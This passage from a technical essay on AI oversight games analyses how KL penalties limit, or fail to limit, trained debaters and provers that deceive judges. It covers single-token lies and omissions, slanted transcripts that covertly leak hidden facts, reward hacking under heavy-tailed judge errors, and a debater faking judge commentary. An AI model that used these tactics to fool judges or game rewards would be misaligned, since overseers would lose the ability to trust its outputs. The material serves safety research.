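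The threshold is less reassuring than it looks because rewards vary within each group. The exact formula uses β · ln of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses in that group. This gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few very persuasive lies can raise the value for the whole deceptive group. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite and no optimum exists.

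If the reference model is equally likely to produce the candid and the slanted version of a sentence, and the judge prefers the slanted one, training makes the slanted version more likely than the candid one at any β. *GARDO* (2025) makes the same point about reward hacking in diffusion models, which many image generators use. When two samples are equally likely under the reference, the flawed reward alone determines which one the trained model favours.

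### One token can carry the deception

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

KL(π || ρ) = Σ E[ KL( π(next token | text so far) || ρ(next token | text so far) ) ].

The sum runs over positions, and the average is over text that the trained policy writes. In a debate, the same rule sums the KL over the debater's speeches, each conditional on what the opponent has already said. So a policy adds to the KL only at positions where its choices differ from the reference's. If it makes one unusual choice and then continues as the reference would after that choice, the rest of the response adds nothing to the KL.

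A flawed 500-token proof might depend on one lemma that does not apply. If the honest reference model states that lemma anyway one time in 20, a prover that always states it incurs a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which averages 0.006 nats per token. All the reasoning after the false premise can be valid, and a judge who misses that one line will accept the proof.

An omission can use even less KL. In the earlier example, a debater stops volunteering the weakest point of its argument, which adds only 0.69 nats. A debater that may choose its own side can also commit early to the answer the judge wants to hear. If the reference model does this against its own belief one time in 50, doing it every time adds 3.9 nats. At β = 0.05, each of these three changes increases the debater's net reward if it wins two more of eight votes.

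The penalty works better against elaborate schemes. A deception that needs five separate steps, each with probability 1/20 under the reference model, adds about 15 nats of KL. This is an advantage over rules that apply only to the final answer, but it favours short, ordinary-looking lies over complicated ones, and the short ones may be harder for a judge to notice.

The best-known evidence that training can concentrate its changes in this way comes from safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used harmful answers to 330 harmful requests to compare the next-token probabilities of safety-tuned Llama and Gemma models with those of their base models. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to such requests,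 and a few words like these account for much of the model's safety. When Qi and colleagues forced the base Llama model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

That measurement used harmful text that the tuned models would almost never write, whereas the KL penalty averages over the trained model's own text. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the safe Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, then measured its divergence from the original on text that the fine-tuned model wrote. This is the same direction of KL divergence that the penalty uses, with an aligned model as the reference. Six gradient steps raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and again the first few tokens had changed the most.

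Young explains this by measuring how much each token narrows down a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the finished text. Once the early tokens have settled the score, later positions contribute nothing to the training gradient. Young also proves that, when the weight on the score is small, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to the variation in the score that the position resolves. Young applies this to harmfulness, but the proof would also work for a judge's verdict, and would then predict that a debater's divergence concentrates at the tokens that decide the verdict. The result assumes light training and that training can adjust each position separately, which real networks do not allow.

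Later work on mathematical reasoning found a similar pattern beyond the opening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that 5% of tokens accounted for 49.9% of the total change in log-probability, mostly tokens where the model had been unsure how to continue. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained model's preferred token was on average about the base model's second choice, so each change requires only a small shift in probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that the performance gains depend on the few tokens that diverge most.

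Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the effect of such tokens directly. They let a base model write its own solutions to 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model only to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The substitutions also made the responses nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones, because each substituted token changed what the base model wrote next.

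Changing a small share of tokens does not always keep the KL divergence small, though. Four percent of a 6,000-token solution is about 240 tokens, and at half a nat each they would add 120 nats, far more than a single lie would. The experiments also concern correct mathematics, and no one was trying to mislead a judge. They support the narrower claim that a model's whole line of argument can depend on a few words that were already likely under the reference model.

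Divergence can also occur later in a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety questions and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a user's intent before it commits to an answer. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announced the decision, and then faded. So the training method affects where the changes fall, and a developer who checks only the opening words of a debater's speeches could miss the decisive change.

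### A correct verdict from a slanted transcript

The discussion so far has treated deception as a way to win an undeserved verdict. A debater can also win a verdict it deserves and use the debate to convey something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) analyzes this case theoretically.

The starting point is an existing debate protocol. Debater A claims that a long randomised computation would answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The computation has too many steps for the judge to check, and some of them stand for questions to a human. A goes through the steps in order and reports the probability that the next bit is 1. A random number that both debaters help to choose then determines the bit. Debater B can stop the debate by disputing a report, and the judge then samples only that step to see who is right. If B never objects, the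 judge accepts the computation's final answer.

Holland and colleagues give A a second aim, to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question. A raises every report by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. They prove two things about this strategy.

The first concerns the verdict. The protocol has a tolerance d, which is at least 150 and is larger for computations whose answers are more sensitive to small errors. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the bias is too small for B to challenge successfully, but A's chance of winning against an honest B stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of answering "yes".

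The second concerns the information the transcript carries about the hidden fact. This grows at least in proportion to Δ² · T, where T is the number of rounds, until little uncertainty remains. The evidence accumulates much as repeated tosses reveal that a coin is slightly unfair. Doubling the length of the debate doubles Δ² · T, and halving the bias cuts it to a quarter.

The leak is slow at the scale the theorem covers. With d at 150, the largest harmless bias is 1/2,400, and Δ² · T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. A round is one step of a computation, closer in size to a token than to a speech, so that many rounds is a lot but not implausible for a very large task. The theorem gives a minimum, and real transcripts could leak faster. Holland and colleagues trained no models, so we don't know whether debaters would learn such a strategy.

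Their informal example is easier to connect to language models. A debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. Every statement is true and the verdict is right, but the judge also forms a belief about blame, which the debate was not meant to test. If that belief is false, the debater still falls short of honesty. The theorem does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones, because it measures how much the transcript reveals, not whether the judge's conclusions are true.

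The KL penalty constrains this behaviour, unlike a rule that checks only the verdict. If the reference's text does not depend on the hidden fact, the information that the debater's text carries about the fact, in nats, cannot exceed the debater's average KL divergence from the reference. This is because the mutual information between the text and the fact equals the debater's smallest average divergence from any distribution that does not depend on the fact, and the reference is one such distribution.

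If the reference shows the judge corroded joints half the time and an undersized beam the other half, a debater can always show whichever one fits its hidden aim. This adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL, because it fixes a single yes-or-no choice. At β = 0.05, that lowers the debater's reward by 0.03, less than a third of the reward for one vote.

Holland and colleagues propose letting B also dispute A's average error over the last W rounds. A consistent bias then becomes detectable at about 1/(d√W), so a window of more than 256 rounds starts to catch biases that were previously harmless. In their theorem, a debater with a bias of at least that size wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time. To settle such a dispute, the judge has to sample every round in the window. Because the check looks for errors in a consistent direction,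 a debater could evade it by raising its reports on odd rounds and lowering them on even ones, and a reader who knew the pattern would learn just as much. Holland and colleagues therefore claim protection against the strategy they study, but not confidentiality for the transcript.

How much a slanted transcript matters depends on how it is used. If developers use only the opening answer, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend, the slant can influence the training judge and little else. If people use the transcripts to make decisions, or developers train models on them, the slant can also affect those decisions and models.

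### Whether these are only worst cases

The inequality describes a policy whose entire divergence from the reference model goes into deception. A defender of the penalty can fairly object that training would seldom produce such a policy. Training moves a policy towards deception only where deception raises its reward, and better honest argument usually raises its reward too.

The formula for the optimum bears this out to some extent. In the earlier case, the reference told a lie once in a million responses, and the lie earned a reward of 1.0 against 0.5 for the usual honest answer. At β = 0.03, the optimal policy lied 95% of the time. If 1% of the reference's responses are honest, well argued and worth 0.8, the optimal policy at the same β lies only 7% of the time and gives the good honest argument 92% of the time. When β falls to 0.02, however, the policy lies 69% of the time, because the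 judge still scores the lie 0.2 higher than the good honest argument.

The objection also has a formal version for judges who only accept or reject. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that, at the penalised optimum, wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as under the reference model. A lie that is only as convincing as the truth therefore does not become more common relative to the truth.

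Accepted wrong answers can still become more common overall. If 30% of the reference's responses are correct answers that the judge accepts, 3% are wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the rest are rejected, then one in 11 accepted answers is wrong. As β falls towards zero, that share stays the same, but the policy stops giving rejected answers, so the rate of accepted wrong answers rises from 3% to 9%. On a question where the reference never gives a correct answer, every accepted response is wrong, and the rate rises to 100%.

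Actual training does not stop at this optimum and can end up better or worse. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network to multiply single digits, with a checker that also accepted one chosen wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training with no KL penalty cut this share to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16.0% and ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. Tripling the learning rate raised the share by 60 percentage points.

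The pattern arose because one network handled all the problems. Each problem whose checker rejected a wrong answer pushed the network away from that answer on every problem, and each problem whose checker accepted it pushed the network toward it. Using a separate copy of the network for each problem removed the pattern.

This suggests that the most dangerous tricks in an oversight game are those that work on the judge whatever the question. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Alice learned to insert fake commentary from the judge, which looks like one of these tricks. A question-specific lie may be less of a threat than the formula implies, because training on other questions can suppress it. This extrapolates from a network with about 100,000 parameters and two-digit answers, and Li and colleagues present their own interpretation of larger models as a hypothesis.

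In Li and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty pulled the network back towards the reference's share, whether or not that was an improvement. With separate wrong answers, raising β to 0.3 undid the beneficial drop and returned the share to its starting point. They conclude that KL is "not a free defense". *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found something related in coding tasks, where a heavier KL penalty suppressed reward hacking but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model. The threshold formula explains why the penalty can suppress useful behaviour along with harmful behaviour. It contains only a reward gap and a reference probability, so an honest argument that is as rare as a lie, and as well rewarded, needs the same β to emerge.

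So the objection refutes the claim that a KL budget will usually be used for deception, but it is much weaker for the prompts where honesty is at stake. Good honest arguments displace lies when the reference can already produce them and the judge rewards them. When a question is beyond the judge's competence, or the rules assign a debater the false side, the honest argument earns little reward, so the gap g is large and the threshold is at its highest.

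An average over all prompts can hide deception that is concentrated on a few of them. Suppose a policy diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats to argue better on 99% of prompts, and deceives every time on the other 1%. If the reference deceives once in a million responses, the policy's average divergence is 0.19 nats, the same as that of a policy that diverges by 0.19 nats on every prompt to argue better. To tell the two apart, developers would have to look at the divergence on each prompt, then read the outliers to learn whether the policy had argued better or deceived.

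## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the failure of KL bounds

A KL budget limits how often a trained policy can do what the reference rarely does, but it does not limit how much reward the policy earns each time. If a judge occasionally gives a response an absurdly high score it doesn't deserve, a policy could produce such a response once in a thousand times, copy the reference otherwise, and earn an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this can happen.

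### Reward as true value plus error

Kwa and colleagues split the reward of a response into two parts:

r(x) = v(x) + ε(x),

where v is how good the response really is and ε is the reward error. When the reference draws the responses, v and ε become random quantities. The results depend on how quickly the chance of a very large error falls as the error grows. An error is heavy-tailed if exp(a·t) · Pr(ε > t) grows without limit for every positive a, which means that the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws such as t^−2 are heavy-tailed, as are log-normal distributions. Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

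The central theorem applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any positive KL budget, however small, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original within the budget.

To prove this, Kwa and colleagues set the original mean to zero and pick a high threshold t. They raise the total probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t as they were. Every value above t is worth at least t, so the new mean is about c or more. For large t, the divergence is at most

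(c/t) · ln(1 / Pr(ε > t)).

For a heavy tail, ln(1 / Pr(ε > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the mean stays at or above c, which can be arbitrarily large.

A second theorem extends the result to language models if the model's choice of token fully determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof reweights each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the divergence between the reweighted policy and the original equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A prover that writes one proof meets these conditions, and so does Alice in the game of Kenton and colleagues as long as Bob and the judge stay fixed. A debater that speaks several times does not, because the opponent's replies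 come between its speeches.

True value behaves differently if it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a limit on KL then limits the average value too, and that the average value returns to the reference's as the divergence goes to zero. Their proof finds the policy with the highest average value for a given divergence, which is an exponential reweighting like π*, and notes that its average is finite when the tail is light. A standard inequality leads to the same place. For any a > 0,

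average of v under π ≤ (KL(π || ρ) + ln E[exp(a · v)]) / a,

where E averages over the reference's responses. A light tail makes the right-hand side finite for some a. Applying the inequality to −v limits how far the value can fall, but this needs a light lower tail as well. If a few responses could be disastrous enough to make the lower tail heavy, no KL budget limits the average damage.

Kwa and colleagues combine these results and call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart. When the error is heavy-tailed and the value is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence but are no better than the reference model.

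### Pareto, exponential and Gaussian errors

Suppose the error follows a Pareto distribution, with Pr(ε > t) = t^−2 for t above 1. The reference then makes an error above one million with probability 10^−12. Let the trained policy do so with probability 0.001. The average of the errors above one million is two million, so this adds about 0.001 · 2,000,000 = 2,000 to the average reward. The divergence is

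0.001 · ln(10^−3/10^−12) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.020 nats.

A higher threshold gives even more reward per nat of KL divergence. Moving a probability of 10^−5 onto errors above one billion adds about 20,000 to the expected reward and 0.0003 nats to the KL divergence.

The same move requires a prohibitively large KL divergence when the tail is light. The table compares the Pareto error with an exponential error of mean 1 and a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The last three columns give the largest increase in average reward that any policy can obtain within a given KL limit.

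| Error distribution | Cost of moving probability 0.001 above one million | Reward gained by that move | Most gain for 0.02 nats | For 1 nat | For 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail t^−2 | 0.02 nats | 2,000 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Exponential | 1,000 nats | 1,000 | 0.21 | 2.15 | 12.6 |
| Gaussian | 500 million nats | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 4.5 |

In the exponential case, the best policy within a KL budget draws errors from another exponential distribution with a higher mean. If the mean rises by g, the divergence is g − ln(1 + g). The gain is close to √(2·KL) for small budgets, and for large budgets each further nat adds slightly more than 1 to the reward.

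If the error ε is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ·√(2·KL). This follows from the inequality above, because the logarithm of E[exp(a·ε)] is then a²σ²/2, and a = √(2·KL)/σ minimizes the right-hand side. A policy whose errors follow the same Gaussian distribution, shifted upwards, reaches this bound exactly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of the same square-root form for any reward whose tails under the reference are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

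### Light-tailed errors that are independent of value

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If value and error are independent and both light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the average value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The theorem's statement omits independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it among the required assumptions.

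This follows from the formula for π*, where exp(r/β) equals exp(v/β) · exp(ε/β). If v and ε are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of v, so the policy selects for value as if there were no error.

Suppose the value is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 3. The optimal policy raises the average value by 1/β and the average error by 9/β, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 5/β² nats. Only a tenth of the increase in reward comes from value, but the average value still rises as β falls.

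The theorem requires the error's tail to fall faster than every exponential, as a Gaussian's does, which is slightly stronger than requiring a light tail. When the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(ε/β) is infinite for any β of 1 or less, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the limit as β goes to zero is undefined.

Both results extend beyond the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study a cruder kind of optimisation, in which the policy gives only responses whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of value and their tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value returns to the reference model's. They prove this by splitting the range of possible values into four regions and showing that selection barely changes the contribution of each. Intuitively, when the sum of value and error is very large, the most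 likely cause is an extreme error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential, and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar division by studying how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimisation proceeds. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

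Independence is the weakest assumption here, because a judge's mistakes surely depend on what it is judging. Kwa and colleagues say that reward models seem to violate it. Earlier experiments found that true quality falls when a policy optimises too hard against a small reward model, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence, though they allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails.

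Kwa and colleagues also show that the result fails under an apparently reasonable weakening of the premise. Suppose the value is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is zero except when the value lies between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The reward is unbiased at every level of value and the errors are light-tailed, but selecting for high reward no longer finds high value. They give the limiting value as 0. It is actually 1, because responses at the top of the interval need the smallest error to pass a given threshold, but the value still stops rising.

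The example gets worse if the noisy interval runs from −3 to −2 instead. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then ends up with a value of −2 as β falls, well below the reference's average of 0, even though all the errors are still unbiased and light-tailed. This version is more worrying for oversight games, because a judge may well be least reliable on the worst arguments, where the debater is trying hardest to confuse it.

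*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and still finds the strong form when the goal is light-tailed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. With dependence, the favourable result for light tails can also fail.

### Tail measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. Both had done reasonably well on a benchmark of reward models.

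They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with the Pythia and Starling reward models. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, each beginning with five random tokens. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest observations. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

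Because sampling misses very rare tricks, they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding token sequences that break a model's safeguards, and ran it for 1,000 iterations. The best sequence scored about 2.2, against about −0.3 for Llama's ordinary responses. Llama would write it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used the sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by

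0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give nothing but the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, and would earn far more.

The evidence from these two models suggests light tails, but Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. Two heavy tails could cancel each other out, although the team thinks this unlikely. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. No reward model with a finite context can be strictly heavy-tailed, because it has a finite number of inputs and hence a highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range.

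Later work mostly agrees about ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on the prompts they were trained for. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, used the Hill estimator on 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found tails that ranged from light to heavy depending on the prompt. Because they scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, a heavy tail in their results means many responses close to the maximum, not a few with enormous scores. None of these measurements covers a language model acting as a judge, the usual arrangement in an oversight game.

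### Whether training would find the tail

The theorems show that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but a training run might never reach them. In the Pareto example, only one in 10^12 of the reference model's responses has a reward error above one million, and no training run samples nearly that many. If such a response appeared, its reward would stand out in the logs, and a developer could fix the reward before training continued.

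This is a good reply when a policy learns only from rewards it has received, but it is weaker when the policy generalises. A model that has learned to pursue the score, and has worked out how the judge computes it, could produce an extreme response it had never tried before. Developers would also find it harder to spot outliers if future training methods relied on an internal signal they could not read.

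Zhang, Li and colleagues provide evidence that a policy can find a heavy tail in the reward that ordinary sampling misses. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, passing the policy's output tokens directly to the reward model without the prompt. Nonsensical token sequences can score very highly in this setup. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the KL divergence grew, the reward kept rising, but the score from a separate reward model that read the decoded text rose and then fell. A debater usually cannot feed raw tokens to its judge, so the experiment shows only that light tails on ordinary text do not guarantee light tails when a policy optimizes against the reward model.

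To isolate the effect of the tail, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a second experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model with β = 1, but raised each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This makes the tail heavy without changing the ranking of responses. Scores from a stronger reward model, which was not used in training, first improved and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Replacing KL with a penalty that weighs large probability ratios more heavily prevented the collapse. Because the stronger reward model is a stand-in for true value, its scores show disagreement between two reward models and do not directly measure a loss of quality.

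When the error is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, so the theory doesn't determine where a run will end. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence both growing large is more likely than divergence going to zero, and true value might grow too. They expect worse results in two situations.

Holding the divergence at a chosen level, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, puts an upper limit on value. Suppose the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Making the errors more extreme increases the divergence, so the policy has to reduce it elsewhere. Once the average reward is large, exploiting errors less often would reduce reward a lot, while lowering the quality of ordinary responses reduces it very little. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect value to end up near the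 reference's.

The other is a run that applies a squashing function to the average reward, so the objective levels off. A tiny chance of an extreme reward is enough to bring the objective close to its ceiling, and the policy can then reduce the KL penalty by returning to the reference almost everywhere. This doesn't work if each response's reward is squashed separately, because then no single response can add much to the average.

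*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds for KL-regularised learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

In most oversight games, the reward for a response is a win probability or a share of votes, so it lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A policy that gives an overrated response once in a thousand times can gain at most 0.001 in average reward, so deception has to be frequent to raise the average much.

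By Hoeffding's lemma, any quantity between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2. The average reward can therefore rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a budget of 0.02 nats. If true value also lies between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to it in both directions, so a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference can be at most 0.1 worse on average. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains either average.

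The exact optimum also obeys a limit on each response. From the formula derived earlier,

π*(x) / ρ(x) = exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1. No response therefore becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. The same bound holds for any group of responses, including all the deceptive ones, whatever mistakes the judge makes and whether or not anyone has thought of the trick. It is stronger than the bound the event inequality gives for a KL budget alone, but it becomes very weak when β is small.

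| β | Largest probability ratio, exp(1/β) | How rare deception must be in the reference to stay below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 1 in 49 billion |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10^14 | 1 in 3 × 10^16 |

To check the reference at β = 0.1, testers would need about 6.6 million responses with no deceptive ones, which is barely feasible. At β = 0.05, they would need about 150 billion.

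The table gives the worst case, and the limit is tighter where the reference already does well. Z is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference's average reward on the prompt, so the ratio is at most exp((1 − r̄)/β). If the reference wins 60% of the time, the ratio at β = 0.1 is at most e^4, or about 55, rather than 22,000. The limit is loosest on prompts where the reference nearly always loses, as an honest reference will when the judge is mistaken about the question.

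The favourable theorem also no longer applies once the reward is bounded, because it needs value to have no upper limit and error to be independent of value. Independence is nearly impossible in a bounded game. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the judge's reward lies between 0 and 1. The judge can then err only by underrating right answers or overrating wrong ones, so the error can be independent of value only if it is always zero.

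*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted mixture of a response's true acceptability and a spurious component. In a two-point example, training with a KL penalty lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

Hsu and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. They drew up to 1,024 answers per question from small language models on mathematics and multiple-choice tests. One method picked an answer with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which imitates the KL-penalised optimum, and another always took the highest-scoring answer. With both, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the average reward kept rising.

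A bounded reward also makes exploits harder to notice. With unbounded rewards, a developer can look for absurd scores. In an oversight game, Alice earns the same reward for winning by writing fake commentary from the judge as for winning with a sound proof, so a developer can't tell the two apart from the reward log.

### Log-odds and open-ended scores

Developers might prefer to use the log-odds, ln(w/(1 − w)), as the reward instead of the win probability w. The win probability changes little once the judge is nearly convinced, which can slow learning. For a language model that judges by answering "yes" or "no", the log-odds is the difference between its raw scores for the two words.

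The log-odds have no upper limit. A win probability of 99% gives a reward of 4.6 and one of 99.99% gives 9.2, so raising the judge's confidence from 99% to 99.99% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 99%.

Suppose the judge gives one in ten of the reference's responses more than a 99% chance of winning, and one in a hundred more than 99.99%. If this pattern continues, the log-odds of winning have an exponential tail with mean 2. When the log-odds are the reward, the penalised objective then has no maximum for any β of 2 or less. If the reward were the win probability instead, the optimal policy at β = 2 would make every response less than 1.7 times as likely as it is under the reference.

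An exponential tail is still light, so a policy could not earn unlimited reward as its KL divergence from the reference model approached zero. It could if the judge's log-odds had a heavier tail, for instance because certain phrases push the judge's raw scores far outside their usual range. The risk is greater if the judge writes a score on a scale with no maximum. A debater that got the judge to write 10^12 in one debate out of a million would add one million to its average reward.

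Clipping removes the tail but requires a larger β. If developers treat any win probability below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%, the log-odds range from −4.6 to 4.6, and at β = 1 the largest probability ratio is 99², or 9,801. They would have to raise β to about 9.2 to reduce that ratio to 2.7, the largest that a plain win probability allows at β = 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can itself misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed would have no extra incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. The warning matters less when all that counts is whether an answer is right.

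## Why an imitation of a trusted policy is a weaker anchor than the policy itself

The bounds so far start from how often the reference itself deceives. But developers rarely have an honest policy whose probabilities they can compute. They have people they trust to argue honestly, and a person cannot supply the probability of every possible response, which the KL divergence requires. So developers train a model to imitate those people and penalise the debater or prover for diverging from that model. Even if the people are honest, which is a large assumption, the penalty can still fail because the imitation gives some probability to things the people would never do.

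*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) uses a theorem and an experiment to argue that an imitation of a trusted policy is a weaker anchor than the policy itself.

### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence can violate it with an example of three coins. The trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitation and the trained coin each land heads 1% of the time. The trained coin's divergence from the imitation is zero, and the trusted coin's divergence from the imitation is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Yet the trained coin's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because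 the trained coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. The same happens with any probability above zero in place of 1%, so making the imitation more accurate does not rule it out unless the imitation is perfect.

An imitation can be a much weaker anchor even when every response has a nonzero probability, as it does in real models. Suppose honest debaters fabricate a quotation in one debate in a billion and their imitation does so in one in a thousand. A policy that always fabricates has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the debaters but only 6.9 nats from the imitation. This error is hard to detect from the training data because the imitation fits each honest debate only 0.001 nats worse than a perfect copy would, so 1,000 debates provide only one nat of evidence against it.

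Training an imitation makes KL(trusted || imitation) small, but the safeguard needs KL(trained || trusted) to be small. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) considers the simple case of finitely many states and actions, and bounds the expert's divergence from a behaviour-cloned policy, which is fitted to the expert's actions by supervised learning. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. However, it averages over the expert's own trajectories, so it doesn't limit the imitation's error in states that the expert never visits.

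If the demonstrations contain n visits to a state, and the expert chose action a on n(a) of them, the cloned policy gives a the probability (n(a) + 1)/(n + A), where A is the number of available actions. With ten actions and 990 visits, an action the expert never chose gets a probability of 1/1,000. In a state with no demonstrations, every action gets 1/10. Always taking an action the expert avoids therefore adds 6.9 nats to the KL penalty in the state with 990 visits and 2.3 nats in the state with none.

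### Bayesian imitators and description length

A large network should generalise better than a table of counts, so Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator to rule out poor learning as the cause of their result. Their Bayesian imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrator acts, each with a prior weight. After every demonstrated action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction, called a Bayes mixture and written ξ, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

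The mixture comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the true demonstrator τ is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w. The mixture then gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that τ gives it, because the other terms in the average cannot be negative. It follows that

KL(τ || ξ) ≤ ln(1/w),

and this limit covers the imitator's whole lifetime. If w is 2^−1000, the total divergence is at most 693 nats, which over a million actions averages 0.0007 nats each.

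But the same inequality holds for every other hypothesis. A policy that exactly follows a hypothesis with weight w′ diverges from the mixture by at most ln(1/w′), however bad the behaviour. Data can reduce w′ only where the hypothesis predicts worse than the others.

Prior weights usually depend on simplicity. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised method whose hypotheses are all those that a computer program can express. A program of ℓ bits gets prior weight 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

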